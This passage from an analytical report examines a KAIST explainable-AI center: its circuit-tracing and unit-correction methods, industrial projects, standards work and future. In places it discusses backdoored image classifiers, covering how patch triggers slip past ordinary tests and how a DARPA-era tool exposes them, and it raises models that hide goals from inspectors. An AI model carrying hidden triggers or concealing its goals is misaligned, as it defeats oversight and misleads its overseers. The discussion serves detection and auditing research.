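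2. Switch off a starting neuron and measure how far the activity of each neuron in the next layer falls. Each fall, as a share of the total, is that neuron's *neuron sensitivity score*. If three neurons fall by 6, 3 and 1, their scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Keep only the unusually high scores.
3. Compare the images that most excite the starting neuron with those that most excite each remaining candidate. The share of the first set that also appears in the second is the *semantic flow score*. Keep candidates with an above-average score.
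4. Repeat from each newly connected neuron until there are no more connections.

The method uses the second score because one neuron can strongly affect another that responds to something unrelated. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by switching them off. In ResNet50, a common image network, this lowered the average output score over 100 images from 17.17 to 6.41. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 15.66, and the same number of neurons outside the circuits only to 16.12. The circuits clearly contain neurons that matter to the output, but random neurons are a weak comparison. The method starts with neurons that are unusually active for the image, and switching those off would probably lower the score more, however they were connected.

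KAIST's press release, *How Does AI Think?*, makes the stronger claim that the experiment directly demonstrated that a circuit recognizes its concept. To show that, the researchers would need to switch off the flag circuit and find that the network no longer recognized flags but still recognized clocks. Their closest result involves a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that the network had classified as a soccer ball. Switching off a circuit associated with soccer balls raised the score for the correct breed.

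They also asked 33 people to rate the circuits. Participants gave an average rating of 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image, and more than 90% found the connections appropriate. Like ratings of heatmaps, these ratings don't test whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

### Correcting faulty units

An earlier project found internal parts and then changed them. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) worked on networks that generate pictures of faces, churches and bedrooms. Many of the pictures had obvious flaws, such as a transparent church. The team labeled 2,000 generated images as normal or flawed and trained a classifier on them. They then used input attribution on the classifier to mark the flawed region of each picture, and gave a high "defective score" to units inside the generator that were active in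 the same regions.

The team then turned down the worst 20% of units in each early layer, multiplying each unit's activity by 0.9 × (1 − its score). A unit with a score of 0.5 would keep 45% of its activity. Human raters judged that this made 47% to 55% of the flawed pictures normal, depending on the subject, and improved at least 86% of them. As side effects, some faces lost their glasses and one church changed shape.

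Tousi and colleagues compared their method with one from GAN dissection, a technique for finding what the units in an image generator do. Teams in the DARPA program had explored the same technique, so the center's work on internal units has a technical connection to the program as well as a shared goal.

Choi has since described similar corrections in speech generators and wants to extend the idea to language models. On the closing slide of a 2025 keynote, Choi asks whether researchers can find units inside language models that behave badly, control them, and correct them without supervision. The talk also covered Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs and Anthropic's auditing agents. Two of the five days of the center's December 2025 tutorial were on mechanistic interpretability in language models, according to KAIST (2025). One session covered Lindsey and colleagues' paper. In another,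 Won Jo, one of Choi's doctoral students, presented a method for tracing the internal causes of a decision in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

The center follows alignment research closely and uses some of the same techniques. But its published circuits are in image classifiers, which are far smaller than commercial language models and can't mislead anyone in conversation. Kwon and colleagues also work with whole neurons, while Anthropic turned to features because neurons in language models have too many meanings.

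The more important difference is that a model may hide its goal, in which case its outputs look normal and there is nothing to label. Choi's example of a badly behaving unit is one that makes "artifacts", meaning visible flaws, and Tousi and colleagues could label 2,000 pictures because anyone can see that a church is transparent. Neither study included a model trained to hide something from the people inspecting it. Experimenting on such a model would be a natural next step for the center, and the AuditBench models are already available for this.

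### DARPA's work on hidden behavior

The DARPA program did test for hidden backdoors in image classifiers. Turek described a Carnegie Mellon tool for finding them, and *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) appears to describe the same tool. In these attacks, the attacker adds a small patch, called the trigger, to some of the training images. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor because the classifier works normally on images without the patch.

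The tool first makes the classifier less sensitive to tiny changes by adding random noise to each image and then removing it. It then alters images until this more robust classifier gets them wrong. If the original classifier is poisoned, the altered images often contain patches of color that resemble the attacker's trigger. A person picks a suspicious patch and pastes it onto other images. If the original classifier misclassifies those images too, it probably has a backdoor.

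Sun and colleagues asked 15 people with some knowledge of machine learning to decide which classifiers were poisoned. The five who used the tool were right 89% of the time, the five who used a version without the noise step were right 68% of the time, and the five who used saliency maps were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. The maps probably didn't help because they showed how the classifier handled clean images, on which a backdoor has no effect. The groups were tiny and the tool works only when the trigger is a patch, but the result is a direct example of a standard explanation failing to reveal what a model has learned.

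DARPA may return to the subject on a larger scale. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for the agency to lead a program on interpretability, AI control and robustness against attack, with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation. According to the plan, developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and this makes advanced AI hard to rely on in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. That reasoning is closer to Amodei's essay than to DARPA's own retrospective.

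## What the center has produced and whom it has influenced

The center reports its output mostly as counts. In the 2022 talk, Choi said the center had produced 87 papers at leading AI conferences, 45 journal papers, 44 open-source projects and 11 industrial projects in its first funding period. A slide in Choi's 2025 talk has a second set of figures but doesn't give the period they cover.

| | First period | Second slide |
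|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | 87 | 106 |
| Journal papers | 45 | 54 |
| Patents | 37 | 51 applications |
| Tutorials | 31 | 12, including briefings |

The second slide probably covers only the second period. A running total of tutorials can't fall from 31 to 12 unless Choi changed the counting method. And if the paper counts were running totals, the whole project would have added only 19 conference papers after 2021. Choi's curriculum vitae alone lists 19 between April 2022 and early 2025, so Choi's colleagues would have published none. Yet they published most of the conference papers in the first period, when the project counted 87 and Choi's curriculum vitae lists 15.

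This is only a rough check, because the CV includes papers on other subjects, such as a program that plays simulated curling. The slide also lists, as one of the center's achievements, an international standard that a Korean participant proposed in 2020, during the first period. Work on that standard continued until 2025, so it could belong to either period. Until the center says which period the slide covers, adding the two columns could count 87 conference papers twice.

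### Faster explanations for a bank

The counts don't show whether anyone outside the project uses the work. One of the better-documented attempts to apply it in business is a project with KakaoBank, a South Korean online bank, to make input attribution fast enough for live services.

Attribution is slow largely because the software has to fill in values for the facts it withholds. A single neutral value is hard to justify, so the software often uses many reference points, such as the records of past applicants. To withhold an applicant's debt, it substitutes each past applicant's debt in turn, runs the model and averages the results. It then does the same for other combinations of facts. With 500 reference points and 100 combinations, one explanation takes 50,000 runs. According to KAIST, conventional methods need hundreds to thousands of reference points, and this amount of computation has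 been a major obstacle to explaining decisions in real time.

The KakaoBank method, called ABSQR, keeps only the reference points that add information:

1. Arrange the model's outputs in a table with a column for each reference point. Many columns turn out to be nearly redundant. If one is close to the average of two others, for example, dropping it loses very little. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank.
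2. Use two standard techniques from linear algebra, singular value decomposition and rank-revealing QR decomposition, to find a small set of columns from which the rest can be approximately rebuilt. The same table always gives the same choice, unlike random sampling.
3. Calculate in advance how much weight each chosen reference point should have, and store the weights for groups of similar cases. For a new applicant, find the closest group and reuse its weights.

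Keeping 50 of the 500 reference points would cut the 50,000 runs to 5,000. In tests on standard datasets from five fields, including finance and marketing, the method was 8.5 times faster on average than using all the reference points, and over 11 times faster at best.

The faster algorithm kept "up to 93.5%" of the slower one's explanation accuracy, so it lost at least 6.5%. KAIST considers this good enough for real-world use. Whether it is depends on the kind of error. A small error in every score may not matter, but an error that changes which fact ranks first would give a rejected applicant the wrong main reason for the decision. KAIST reports no tests with loan officers or customers.

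KakaoBank and the center's plug-and-play grant helped pay for the research, and KakaoBank researchers are among the paper's authors. They presented it at a computer science conference in November 2025. KAIST's announcement describes a technology the team has developed and tested, and the bank's representative promises only continued research and new services. Neither says that KakaoBank's customers already receive these explanations.

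### Steel and INEEJI

The center's industrial work has gone furthest in manufacturing, where it is also hardest to tell explanation from prediction. Choi worked with the steelmaker POSCO on a deep-learning system that predicts and controls the molten iron in a blast furnace. In July 2017, the month the center's project began, POSCO gave Choi an award for estimating the iron's temperature, so at least part of this work is older than the center.

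According to Choi's web page, *Jaesik Choi*, the Korean government named the system a national core technology in June 2019, and the World Economic Forum chose the joint project as a "Lighthouse Factory" a month later. Choi used the furnace as an example in the 2022 talk on explainable AI. But the honors are for prediction and control, and a furnace operator can benefit from an accurate temperature forecast without knowing why the model made it.

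The same problem arises with INEEJI, the company Choi founded in January 2019 and still runs as chief executive. INEEJI raised 5.5 billion won in May 2022 and 11.1 billion won in December 2023, for a total of 16.6 billion won, more than the center's 13-billion-won grant for the second period. ZDNet Korea reported in October 2026 that the company plans to list on KOSDAQ, South Korea's technology-heavy stock market, in 2027.

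INEEJI sells what it calls "explainable AI–based prediction and control". *INEEJI Co., Ltd*, its exhibitor profile for the MWC Barcelona trade fair, says that steel, cement, oil-refining, petrochemical and battery manufacturers use its products. The profile attributes benefits such as higher efficiency, steadier quality and lower costs to combining prediction and control with a search tool, which lets operators ask questions in ordinary language and find past cases similar to the current one. Similar cases can help an operator judge a forecast, which is also the aim of the center's weather interface, so the search tool may provide a real explanation in daily use. But the profile doesn't say how often operators use it, or whether it helps them catch wrong predictions.

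INEEJI and the center are closely linked. Choi's 2022 slides credit one explanation algorithm jointly to "INEEJI/KAIST". INEEJI's office is in the same building in Seongnam, south of Seoul, as a KAIST research center that Choi also directs. In March 2025 the science ministry, which funds the center, recognized INEEJI's "predictive explainable artificial intelligence" as a national strategic technology. Through these links, the center's research can reach factories directly. They also make it hard to tell how much of INEEJI's success comes from the center, since a customer might buy the software for its forecasts alone.

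Other companies have used the center's methods to examine or repair models. For Samsung, the researchers changed a speech generator's internal activity to correct mispronunciations without retraining it. For Hyundai, they developed an attribution rule for evaluating models, according to KAIST's *XAI Center*. The rule appears to be the one Chang and colleagues published. Both projects are more useful to the engineers who build a model than to end users.

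### The international specification and Korean law

In a 2025 talk, Choi credited the center's program with leading work on the world's first international standard on explainable AI. Jaeho Lee proposed it in November 2020 to the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They published it in September 2025 as ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. The United States has since adopted it unchanged, according to ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 (2026)*.

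According to ISO (2025), the specification describes ways to meet the explainability needs of different groups, including researchers, policy makers and end users, and gives guidance on which methods suit which needs over an AI system's life. This scope is broader than DARPA's focus on end users. Because the specification is guidance, following it wouldn't in itself show that a bank's customers understood their explanations.

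The center's part in writing the ISO document is unclear. Choi's slide lists Lee as the "participant" behind the proposal, which suggests a role in the Korean program but doesn't show whether Lee worked at the center. ISO's catalog entry names no contributors. It is reasonable to say that the program helped start the document, but there is little basis for crediting the center with its contents. The center is still interested in the subject, and Jinsil Lee, one of Choi's graduate students, is working on a definition of explainability for use in standards.

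Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for loan screening and hiring. A company that provides such a system must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the data used to train it. The duty applies only as far as explanation is technically feasible. Faster explanation methods such as KakaoBank's could therefore make it harder for a bank to argue that explaining each decision is impractical.

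Only indirect evidence connects the center with this duty. KAIST's announcement about KakaoBank mentions increasingly strict regulatory demands but not the Act. KAIST's listing of the program for the center's December 2025 tutorial mentions the Act in the summary of a talk by an employee of the internet company Naver. One of the center's finance projects builds models that adapt to changing rules, such as the Basel Accords on how much capital banks must hold, but that is a different problem from explaining a decision to the person it affects.

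Choi now has a formal policy role as a member of the National AI Strategy Committee and leader of its manufacturing task force. The appointment came in November 2025, almost a year after the National Assembly passed the Act, so it can't have influenced the original text. It could affect how the government promotes AI in factories, which is also INEEJI's market.

### Influence on other researchers

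Two of Choi's most prominent papers address the whole field. The 2019 article with Gunning received a Frontiers of Science Award in 2025. A 2024 manifesto on the open problems of explainable AI, known as "XAI 2.0", won its journal's best paper award in December 2025. Luca Longo led the manifesto, and Choi was one of 19 authors. The awards are good evidence of Choi's standing among XAI researchers but much weaker evidence that other groups use the center's methods, since neither paper was mainly intended to introduce one. Citations of the technical papers, such as those on Relative Attributing Propagation and correcting image generators, would be better evidence of that use.

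Choi's first two doctoral students are now assistant professors in Seoul. Anh Tong joined Korea University in March 2024, and Haedong Jeong joined Sogang University a year later. Jeong was a joint first author of the work on correcting image generators and is well placed to continue it. Tong's papers with Choi are mainly about statistical models of data that change over time, so Tong's appointment has less to do with explaining neural networks.

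The center may have reached more people through teaching. Besides the 31 online tutorials, Choi counts ten open workshops and three international gatherings in the first period. The December 2025 tutorial was open to students, researchers and people in industry, and some sessions were in English.

Alignment research has more clearly influenced the center than the reverse. Choi's 2025 talk covers Anthropic's early work on circuits in transformers and its 2023 statement of views on AI safety. At the tutorial, Nari Kim, a research professor at the center, taught sparse autoencoders, transcoders and model diffing, which compares the insides of two models to find what changed. Alignment papers that build on the center's methods would be the best evidence of influence in the other direction. They would most likely build on its concept circuits, but these date only from 2025.

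KAIST's descriptions of the center's projects don't mention South Korea's AI Safety Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. One current project on a related topic, AI Guardians, aims to make AI robust, controllable and unbiased, and plans to set up international cooperative bodies. The center and the institute may still have informal contacts that project descriptions wouldn't include.

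It is also hard to compare the center's software with DARPA's. The library that DARPA planned became the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), which still has a website. The center has 44 open-source projects and the Plug and Play XAI framework. The number of projects measures only what the center has released. A fair comparison would require data on how many people outside each program have installed the software and whether they kept using it.

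### After December 2026

The center's main grant ends this month. General searches for news of the center turn up no successor to it, though they could easily miss a plan that the ministry has not announced in public. The center does have other projects, several of which continue its earlier work:

- A weather project is building an AI agent to help professional forecasters make decisions and reduce their workload. It follows the explanation interface, which KAIST now lists as a past project.
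- The kidney-injury project aims to show doctors which of a patient's risk factors they can change. That would be more useful than a list of everything that raised the risk, because a doctor can stop a drug but can't change a patient's age.
- ADD-XAI looks for faults inside neural networks and repairs them without labeled examples. It began with image generators and has since expanded to neural networks in general.
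- Another project studies how the parts of a transformer combine what they have learned, and then aims to use this to handle new data without further training.

KAIST doesn't give end dates for these projects, so some may not outlast the main grant. ADD-XAI is the closest to alignment research, because a hidden goal also comes without labeled examples. Its name suggests it is the Agency for Defense Development project, for which Choi listed funding only in 2023 and 2024. If so, the work most relevant to hidden behavior has had a small budget, and its future is uncertain.
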